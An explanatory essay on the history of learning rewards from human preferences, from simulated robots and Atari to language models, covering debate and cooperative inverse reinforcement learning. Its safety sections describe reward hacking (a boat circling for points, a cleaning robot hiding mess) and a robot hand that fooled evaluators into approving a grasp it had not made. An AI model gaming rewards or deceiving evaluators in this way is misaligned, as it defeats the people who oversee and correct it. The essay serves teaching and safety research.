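# Learning rewards by asking people questions: from simulated robots and Atari games to language models

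## Tasks with no written reward, and the two settings in which they were studied

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system for a task whose goal is hard to write as a formula. People look at samples of the system's behaviour and pick the ones they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns behaviour that the reward model predicts people will prefer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit the method with a decisive part in steering large language models towards human objectives. Between 2016 and 2020, a small group of researchers, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed it into roughly its present form, starting with simulated robots and Atari video games and later moving to text.

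### Reward, policy and demonstration

Hopper is a one-legged robot that exists only inside a physics simulator. Many times a second the simulator reports an observation (roughly, where the robot's joints are and how fast they are moving) and a policy replies with an action, the torques to apply at the joints. The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to do, and the part that training changes. A reward function gives a number to each step. In Hopper's standard task the number is high, more or less, when the robot is moving quickly to the right. Reinforcement learning is trial and error on the policy: it makes the actions that led to more reward likelier, so as to raise the expected total

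$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

A programmer can write the reward function for running to the right in a line or two of code, since the simulator already tracks the robot's speed. For a backflip, the programmer has to specify, in joint angles and heights, what counts as a flip, how much reward to give for half a flip, and how much to subtract for a clumsy landing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two household examples of the same problem, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function.

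One way around this is to demonstrate the task. In imitation learning, the policy copies a person's demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm works out a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it. Both need a person who can perform the task, which is difficult with a body as unlike ours as Hopper's. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, pointed out that many robots have too many moving parts to control from a simple panel, and that flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Judging is easier, because someone who could never steer Hopper through a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. Christiano and colleagues hoped that such judgments might also keep more capable systems working toward what people want.

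For each question, a labeler (the person answering) watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and either picked the better one, marked a tie, or said that the two could not be compared.

The same terms apply to language models. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. If the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action, the model is a policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) use the model's probabilities to define a policy for producing a summary $y$ of an article $x$. The reward $r(x, y)$ is given for the finished summary, whereas Hopper receives a reward at every step.

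For language models, the counterpart to demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning. Researchers take a model already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on finished examples of the task, such as Reddit posts paired with summaries people wrote for them. People can write summaries, so the objection based on Hopper's anatomy doesn't apply. Ziegler and colleagues were concerned instead that many language tasks have too few examples or none, and that the scores a program can compute are poor stand-ins for the real goal.

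### Two distinctions, four cases

These experiments differ in whether the system acts in a simulated environment or in text, and in whether a program or a person sets the standard of success. The two properties are easy to confuse because simulated tasks tend to have known scores, as Atari games do, while summaries don't come with scores. All four combinations occur, though, and each allows a different kind of check.

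| | A program sets the standard | People set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy acts in a simulator** | Atari with its score hidden. Check: the score itself | A simulated robot taught to backflip. Check: watch it |
| **The policy writes text** | Text scored by a sentiment classifier. Check: the score, and the best score attainable | Summaries judged by people. Check: ask people again |

In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the policy in seven games. They blacked out the part of the screen that shows it, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also stopped signalling when the player lost a life or the game ended, because an ending that always follows failure hints at the goal. Apart from what it could infer from the game's images, the policy could learn the goal only from the answers to comparisons.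 The games still kept score out of the policy's sight, so the researchers could compare its score with that of a policy trained on the real score.

A reward function $r$ *generates* a labeler's preferences if the labeler prefers one clip to another whenever $r$, summed over the steps of the clip, is higher. If a known $r$ generates them, a policy that has learned what the labeler wants should collect a high total of $r$, ideally almost as much as a policy trained directly on $r$. A program can also use a known $r$ to stand in for the labeler, always choosing the clip with the higher total. These synthetic labels are nearly free and contain no mistakes, so if a run on human answers does worse than a run on synthetic labels, the cause is more likely to be the people or the way they worked than the algorithm.

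The experiments depend on that condition, and the researchers worked to meet it. They told labelers to play each game for five minutes before judging any clips, and gave them a guide to good play (in Enduro, pass as many cars as you can and don't get passed). They also removed the deduction for large torques from the simulated robots' standard rewards, because nobody can see a torque in a video. A hidden-score experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover a goal that the labelers already know from their instructions and can see on the screen. It is a fair test of the method, but we can learn little from it about goals that people hold vaguely, or whose success doesn't show in a second or two of video.

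The backflip task uses the same simulator but has no score to hide. The researchers answered 900 comparisons themselves, in under an hour, and then published a video. Their paper calls this kind of evaluation "qualitative". The researchers state the goal in ordinary language, ask a person how well the behaviour meets it, and let readers see for themselves. The paper also says that this is the situation in which the method would be useful in practice. Because there is no true reward, the results can't be plotted against one, and no program could answer in the labeler's place. The people who wanted the backflip also judged the clips, so the demonstration doesn't show how well strangers would have taught it. However, a backflip is easy to recognise, so anyone who watches the video can check the result in a few seconds.

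Text can have a hidden score as well. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its output (the log odds that a text is positive) as the reward for continuing passages from books. The policy received 32 to 64 tokens of a book and wrote 24 more. A simulated labeler always picked whichever of four continuations the classifier scored highest. As in Atari, the researchers could see how many answers were needed before a policy trained with the reward model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the score.

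They could also see something that the Atari experiments could not show, namely how good the best possible policy would have been. Their training included a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy drifts away from the language model it started as. With that penalty in place the optimal policy has a known form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

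Here $\rho$ is the original language model, $r$ is the classifier's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The formula multiplies the original model's probability for each continuation by a factor that grows exponentially with the continuation's score. The researchers sampled a large number of continuations from $\rho$ and reweighted them by this factor to estimate how far the trained policy fell short of the optimum. This method is practical only while the policy stays fairly close to $\rho$, because otherwise the continuations that matter almost never turn up in the sample.

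A review classifier may not measure what readers mean by a "positive and happy" passage, and the classifier's own scores can't show whether it does. Ziegler and colleagues therefore ran the task again with people choosing the continuations. Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to the policy trained on the classifier in 77% of contexts. Both versions used text and the same starting model, but one took its reward from the classifier and the other from human judgments. This is a good reason to treat the source of the reward separately from the medium.

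For summaries, no program supplies even a rough version of the truth. Ziegler and colleagues report ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. But their goal was to optimize the reward that people define, and the only direct test of that is to ask more people. They call it "perilous" to use the same pool of labelers who supplied the training answers. If the policy wins such a comparison, it has fitted those labelers' judgements, but the judgements may not capture what anybody cared about. Training also pushes the policy to exploit quirks in how the labelers work.

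The judgements are also noisy. When the researchers each picked the best of four samples, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and on summaries of Reddit posts they agreed with the hired labelers 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Backflips and summaries are both human-judgement tasks, meaning that success can be established only by asking people, but summaries are much harder to judge. A failed backflip is easy to see, while a reader can't tell whether a summary is true without having read the article.

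### Reward learning before 2017

Most of the method's components predate its deep-learning version. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone described in 2009, a person watched a program play and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. A linear model learned to predict the key presses from features of the situation and the action, and the program took the action with the highest predicted approval. It did not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that a human trainer already considers consequences before pressing a key.

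In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the car took an action about every 150 milliseconds. Trainers could not react to each action separately, so the system spread the credit for each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris and 19 trained cars, and at least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. The Tetris programs cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. No earlier program had learned so quickly, although the best earlier ones cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. The game's own reward was hidden from the learner and used only to measure its performance, as in the Atari experiments eight years later.

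Kaufmann and colleagues trace the use of preferences, as opposed to approval signals, to two independent papers of 2011. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) is one of them, and it was motivated by swarm robotics. The goal there belongs to the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward to give a single robot, and nobody can play the part of one. The paper proposed that an expert instead rank each new demonstration by the robot against earlier ones. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the rankings steered the search directly, without a learned model. The "expert" was a rule that preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

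The sequel, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), chose what to show next by how useful the answer was likely to be. It matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings on Mountain Car and on a toy model of cancer treatment. A rule again gave the answers. Two numbers described the whole state of each problem: position and speed for the car, and tumour size and toxicity for the patient.

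In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, argued that two short clips are easier to compare than two complete runs. Both clips started from the same state, so the simulator had to be able to start from any chosen state. They tested the idea on four small control problems, using policies with 12 to 100 adjustable numbers. Here too, a program answered the questions. It had access to a good policy and tended to choose the clip that looked more like that policy's behavior.

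In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) studied a task closer to those that matter in practice, robot grasping, for which they said no reliable measure of success was available. They asked a human expert about a subset of the robot's attempts, and found that the learned reward carried over to a similar grasping task. By the end of 2016 there was enough work of this sort for Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) to write a 46-page review, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

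Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the basic approach of the 2012 *APRIL* paper and that their way of asking for feedback is close to Wilson's. They considered earlier systems too limited, because those systems handled only a handful of dimensions and assumed that reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. "Hand-coded" is slightly unfair to *APRIL*, which did use a weighted sum but built its features automatically by clustering the robot's sensor and motor readings. Still, a weighted sum of that kind is unlikely to work on Atari screen images. They also doubted that Wilson's method would work on complex tasks or with real human answers.

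Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as one of scale. They used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on games seen only as images. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the answers in the benchmark tasks. Learning to play Atari games takes thousands of hours of experience, of which the labelers saw less than 1%. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, whose experiments ranked entire runs, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

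## The argument for asking people questions

The researchers who taught a simulated robot to backflip gave safety as their reason. OpenAI's safety team wrote in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that the method spares people from writing goal functions, which can lead to dangerous behaviour if they are even slightly wrong. Leike, Martic and Legg made the same argument for DeepMind a day earlier in *Learning through human feedback* (2017).

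The argument is roughly that people have many goals that nobody can write down as a formula. If a programmer writes an approximate formula, a system that optimises it hard enough may do harm. People can still recognise good behaviour, even if they couldn't demonstrate or describe it. But a learning system needs far more judgements than people can practically supply, so a model has to predict most of them from a few real answers.

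Christiano and colleagues turned this into four requirements for a method:

- It should work on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it.
- People who aren't experts should be able to teach with it.
- It should scale to large problems.
- It should be economical with people's feedback.

### Goals nobody can write down

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the claim that human values are too complex for simple rules. By values they mean a person's detailed preferences between options, corrected by reflection, rather than general goals such as happiness. One difficulty is that a system has to recognise the things in the world that a rule about values refers to. A rule about gender needs a model that can identify gender, and they cite a study in which commercial classifiers had error rates of 1% on white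 men and up to 34% on Black women. People also have sound intuitions that they can't explain, so a programmer can't write these down as rules.

Irving and Askell propose asking people about specific cases rather than trying to state a rule. People make many judgments about whether one action or outcome is better than another, and a model trained on their answers acquires the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that people have. For a system that produces sentences, "better" mixes fact with value, so "Rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain" would both count as good things to say.

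Asking people questions works only if a model can learn what they want from examples. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists this as an assumption. In support, it notes that most people manage to work out what others intend, and that neural networks had already learned concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog.

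Many goals do have formulas, though, including the backflip. OpenAI published a one-line reward for it alongside the results, although Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone would engineer one. The formula multiplies the speed of Hopper's backward rotation by a sum of terms for height, effort at the joints and backward movement, and a robot trained on it does flip. The team defended their method by saying that the formula took them two hours to write, while the comparisons took less than an hour, and that the formula's flip was "a lot less elegant". This is evidence from one task, and the people who judged the elegance had built the method. It supports the more modest claim that judging is sometimes quicker than programming and gives a better result.

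If a formula can define the reward exactly, as it can for winning a board game, there is little reason to ask people questions. Christiano and colleagues didn't dispute this, but they hoped that in the long run learning from preferences would be no harder than learning from a programmed reward.

### What a slightly wrong formula can do

A year before the backflip, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described how a wrong objective causes accidents, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues chose to leave out superintelligent machines because they thought such scenarios led to needless speculation. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, later co-wrote the 2017 paper.

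If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can earn that reward by shutting its eyes. If its designers notice that a clean office usually goes with heavy use of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, it can earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

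OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a real case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, their policy steered the boat in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. The boat crashed into others and caught fire, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classed the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards progress on the way to the goal. Shaping rewards make learning easier, but they can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

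*Concrete Problems* suggests that the same few causes lie behind failures in very different systems, for example a sensor that shows only part of what matters. This was its answer to the expected objection that these failures are blunders by individual designers, who should simply choose better objectives. A later mathematical paper, *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, gives this view some support. It calls a pair of rewards unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. Among all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant, and a constant reward teaches nothing. Useful unhackable pairs can exist when the set of policies is limited. The theorem doesn't establish how often a policy will raise one reward while lowering the other, or how much harm that will do.

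A reward model is also a slightly wrong formula, which is a problem for the argument. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that a learned reward might be absurdly high for some unusual input, and a policy could find that input. They added that a system whose reward depends on a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but in the same post they warned that reward models built from neural networks could have "unnatural" regions of high reward. Leike and colleagues called this possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

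The answer in all these papers is to keep asking people questions. A labeler who compares a clip of a boat circling with one of a boat racing will choose the race, and that choice changes the reward model. The score in CoastRunners, by contrast, will always reward circling in the lagoon. This is a good reason to prefer a reward that people can correct, although they have to notice what needs correcting.

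### Judging what you could not do

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. People can demonstrate how to pick up a block, but they can only judge a backflip by the simulated robot Hopper. Some tasks are too hard for people even to judge without help.

They compare the first two cases to a famous distinction in computer science. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains problems whose solutions it can check quickly, even if finding them might take forever. Let $H$ stand for the person's judgement and $q$ for the question. A system that imitates the person can learn $H(q)$, the answer they would give. A system that learns from the person's verdicts looks for any answer $x$ they would accept:

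$$\exists x.\; H(q, x)$$

The person doesn't have to be able to think of $x$. Leike and colleagues' other main assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Someone who judges only outcomes doesn't have to know which of a thousand earlier actions led to a good outcome, because the learning algorithm determines that. They thought this could make a system much better at a task than its teacher, which seldom happens when a system copies demonstrations.

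They also gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking the answer is about as much work as answering the question. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

OpenAI's announcement included a case in which people judged wrongly. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but they could do this because they knew that the hand was empty. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

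### What an answer costs

The cleaning robot's owner might ideally reward it according to how happy they would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight and suggested, among other things, training a model on the rare careful evaluations and using it to estimate the rest. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed verdict well, and that looking for visible dirt predicts it almost as well and takes less effort. The researchers also proposed a toy version, in which an Atari player learns from a handful of questions about how many points it has just scored. The 2017 experiments used a similar method, with people's comparisons in place of points.

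Christiano and colleagues worked out that a day of Atari training cost about $25 in rented computing, while 5,000 answers took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. At that rate, paying someone to watch a thousand hours of play and reward every moment would cost more than $7,000 for a single game. The published version of their abstract gives the share of behaviour that labelers saw as about 0.1%, revised from under 1%. Since the answers now cost about as much as the computing, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of answers further. But three of the same researchers, Leike, Martic and Legg, wrote for DeepMind that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips was still too many for real-world problems.

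The saving depends on the model being right about the 99.9% of behaviour that nobody looked at. Leike and colleagues pointed out that machine-learning models usually give meaningful predictions only for inputs like those in their training data, but a policy keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged as it learns. They hoped that more capable systems would make this easier. A system that has already learned something about fairness or cooperation for other tasks might need only a few answers to connect those ideas to what its user wants.

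Irving and Askell similarly hoped that a system could learn about the world from books and the internet, and would need people's answers only to distinguish good patterns from bad. Even so, they couldn't rule out that training a system to do most economically valuable work would require tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions.

### Why the questions had to be in language

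Video clips are a slow way to explain what you want. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Amodei suggested language as a denser kind of feedback, which would let a person tell the algorithm more in less time. He had in mind using the method for tasks such as writing, organising events and technical support, which all consist largely of words.

Ziegler and colleagues gave further reasons two years later. People express ideas about values in natural language, so a method that works only on robots and games can't be used for most of what people would want to teach. Training a language model only on finished examples also has a practical problem, because the model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and a long conversation gives it many chances to drift away from the examples. And no one can say what a good conversation is without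 asking the person who took part in it.

Their safety argument concerned tasks that people can't judge unaided. By 2018 there were several proposals for having AI systems help the judge:

- In *iterated amplification*, people break a hard question into easier ones, and a model learns to give answers that fit the breakdown.
- In *recursive reward modeling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed, a system trained on an easier task helps people evaluate the next system. To train a writer of fantasy novels, for instance, the user would rely on an assistant that summarises the plot and checks the grammar.
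- In *debate*, two systems argue in front of a person.

All of them require the system to communicate with people, and Ziegler and colleagues presented their work on text as a step towards that.

The debate proposal shows most clearly how talking can help a person judge answers. Two systems receive a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system said the most true and useful things, and each system learns to win. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The user knew nothing about passport services but can follow the exchange and choose.

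With one reply allowed, the judge is now evaluating

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y)$$

which means that there is an answer $x$ that survives every possible objection $y$. More turns add more alternations. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, a judge who can make only quick checks can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

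Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, and how many of them are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice can't win with a false total if Bob plays well, even though the judge never counts the primes.

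There is no such proof for people and ordinary questions. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether this is true.

### When people answer badly

Irving and Askell devote much of their paper to the reasons people's answers go wrong. People have biases in both reasoning and ethics, and when asked for a quick comparison, they tend to give their first reaction. They may also lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, judging whether an injury was malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, need more thought than anyone can give them.

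The right answer sometimes also depends on the community. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Asking earlier players how much a person *should* return may reveal what counts as correct in that community, while asking how much most people *do* return may not.

Irving and Askell reply that a right answer can exist even when nobody is able to give it. The system should aim for the answer a person would give if they had been shown their biases and had access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are careful not to rely on it too heavily. They quote the economist Robert Sugden's objection to picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell", and they accept that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people.

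Irving and Askell propose asking people better questions. Instead of asking "Do you prefer A or B?", researchers would ask "Do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?" One of their examples builds on a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés, some with white-sounding names and some with African American-sounding ones. The names changed the rate of replies. Irving and Askell suggest repeating the judgement with a short debate. Any argument against a candidate that rested on the name would look plainly racist, and some judges might change their minds. Nobody had run this experiment, and they note that its participants, unlike the employers, would know they were in one.

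In 2018 and 2019, there was little evidence that debate helps a weak judge. Irving and colleagues trained a program to act as the judge by recognising handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two other programs, one honest and one lying, then each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. Because the judge was a neural network with no opinions about the digits, the experiment didn't test the researchers' main worry about human judges, that they readily accept arguments for what they already believe.

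Irving and Askell also informally tried debates between human experts. In the first, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the second, judges could interrupt to ask for explanations, and all of them picked the honest side. Irving and Askell said these transcripts weren't real data, but guessed that debate corrects judges' biases above some level of judge ability, and that below it the debaters learn to exploit those biases. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether people could judge fairly if the debaters were much better at persuasion than they are.

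If people still can't agree or don't know, Irving and Askell would have the system choose an action that is acceptable either way, or do nothing and wait for more discussion. They admit that a driver whose brakes have failed can't wait, but they think waiting is usually possible for long-term decisions and, with luck, safe.

### Approval and values

Asking better questions improves people's answers, but a reward model still learns to predict those answers. Irving and Askell note that a system trained this way may have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best". It could mislead people without intending to, because a plausible mistake scored well in training. For example, it might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because some listeners find that language more convincing.

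How much this matters depends on what the system is supposed to learn. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by Christiano on the website Arbital, distinguishes two senses in which an AI might "learn what I want". An ambitious system would know a person's long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. A narrow one learns the smaller goals the person is working on at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment. A backflip is a very narrow goal, and approval of a two-second clip is good evidence about it. The 2017 paper ends with the hope of putting powerful systems "in the service of complex human values", but approval of a short clip is much weaker evidence about values of that kind.

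The argument also concerns one person at a time. Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to weigh one user's against another's. They claimed that reward modeling would work with any ethical outlook, given enough feedback. Irving and Askell also wrote mainly about a single individual, because they considered that hard enough. Neither paper defends the mixture of opinions that a model learns from many labelers' answers.

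Even for a simple task and a single labeler, it isn't obvious what an answer measures. An anonymous reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper for the 2017 NIPS conference suspected that people respond to something closer to *value*, the total reward they expect to follow from a situation, than to the reward earned within the clip. For example, a labeler might prefer a clip in which nothing has been scored yet but a score is clearly coming. The reviewer thought this could explain why policies trained on comparisons sometimes did better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work together to maximise the person's reward. In this special case, the person can only state preferences, and what the robot should conclude from them depends on what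 the person was judging.

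## Asking questions as a cooperative game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a person and a robot both act and share one payoff, the person's reward. Only the person knows what earns that reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the problem of giving a robot the right objective. Later papers mostly call such games assistance games.

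If a robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from watching people make their morning coffee, and adopted that reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. The shared payoff fixes this by rewarding the robot only when the person gets coffee. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people behave as if no robot were there. Somebody making coffee efficiently never shows where the backup supplies are, and a robot that only watches can't ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

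### The definition, and a way to solve it

Formally, the game is

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the person ($H$) and to the robot ($R$).
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the players take those actions in state $s$.
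- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, describes what this person wants, and it stays fixed for the whole game.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ gives the probability of each starting state and each $\theta$. Both players know it.
- $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

At the start, only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. Both players' policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the person's can also depend on $\theta$. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Teaching and asking turn up in good solutions, even though neither is part of the definition, because a robot that knows more about $\theta$ gets more reward for both players.

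Games in which several players share a payoff but have separate private information are extremely hard to solve in general, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. This one is easier because $\theta$ is the only secret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "if you prefer tea, reach for the kettle; if you prefer coffee, reach for the grinder". The person's action then reveals something about $\theta$, and the robot's belief $b$ changes by Bayes' rule:

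$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

The two-player game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that can't see part of the state. Its state takes only $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ values. The robot needs to remember only the current state of the game and its belief about $\theta$.

POMDPs are still hard to solve, and this one is harder because the coordinator chooses among rules that give the person an action for every value of $\theta$. With five actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $5^{10}$ such rules, nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes that exponential factor without losing optimality, by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also drops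 the assumption that the person acts rationally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes planning over beliefs as intractable for a robot that has to decide while it is running. It offers a short-horizon approximation that is exact when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

The reduction also assumes that someone can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave open how two independent players would reach matching policies.

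### Why an expert demonstration can be poor teaching

Their example is a small factory that makes paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes a batch alone, either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that the person likes staples slightly better. An expert who maximises only the immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects experts to behave this way learns that $\theta$ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, for 0.02 less immediate reward, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

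The person should keep making one of each until the two plans are worth the same:

$$2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta) = 1 + 50$$

This gives $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.45, and by symmetry the upper limit is $51/92$, or about 0.55. The expert would make one of each only at exactly $\theta = 1/2$. The theorem establishes only that games like this exist, not how common they are, but the cause is fairly ordinary. An efficient demonstration shows which option is best and may show very little about how much better it is.

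Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a grid with areas of high and low reward, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions for each condition. The expert path went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A path chosen to be informative also visited other good areas, and the robot that watched it inferred the reward function more accurately and then collected more reward. A program played the person in both cases, so the experiment gives evidence about what good teaching would look like but not about whether people teach that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would. If they do, a robot that assumes every demonstration is just an attempt to collect the most reward will misinterpret the people who teach it best.

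### What comparisons keep and what they drop

In Christiano and colleagues' version, the person can only state preferences. This version keeps much of the game, since the goal is still the person's reward, which is hidden from the policy, and information about it keeps arriving while the policy acts. But the person can't step into the simulator to help or demonstrate, and the policy has no way to query the person.

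A separate process chooses which pairs of clips to ask about, using a rough measure of the reward model's uncertainty, while the policy learns only to maximise the currently predicted reward. The policy has no action for asking a question, and it gets no reward for behaviour that would make an informative clip. It also gets no information about how uncertain the prediction is, because its reward is a single number averaged over several reward models.

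Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that will learn nothing more about $\theta$ should maximise reward for the mean of its belief. The 2017 policy behaves this way from the start of training, roughly as though people had already answered the last question.

A small example shows what this can cost. A robot is 60% sure that you want tea, and otherwise you want coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a question costs 0.1 because it bothers you. If the robot makes tea at once, it can expect 0.6. If it asks, and you answer truthfully, it makes the right drink for certain and ends up with $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. At 95% certainty, acting wins by 0.95 to 0.9. With $p$ for the robot's confidence in its best guess and $c$ for the cost of a question, the gain from asking is

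$$(1 - c) - p$$

so here the robot should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If you mumble and it mishears one answer in ten, asking brings only 0.8, and the threshold falls to 80%.

A policy trained on the current estimate makes tea in both cases, because its reward model predicts 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, and the choice depends only on which is higher. The separate process that picks the questions might pick one about a choice that the policy will never face. Christiano and colleagues knew about this second problem. They wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information, and left that to future work.

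The loss is probably small for a backflip, because the goal is the same every time and a late answer still improves later flips. Drinks are different, because what you want this afternoon may be impossible to learn from earlier training.

### One module or two

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, generalises this contrast. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah described reward learning as a system with two modules, one that works out what the person wants and another that acts on the result. In assistance, a single module does both, and finding out about $\theta$ is one of the actions it may take because it expects them to help.

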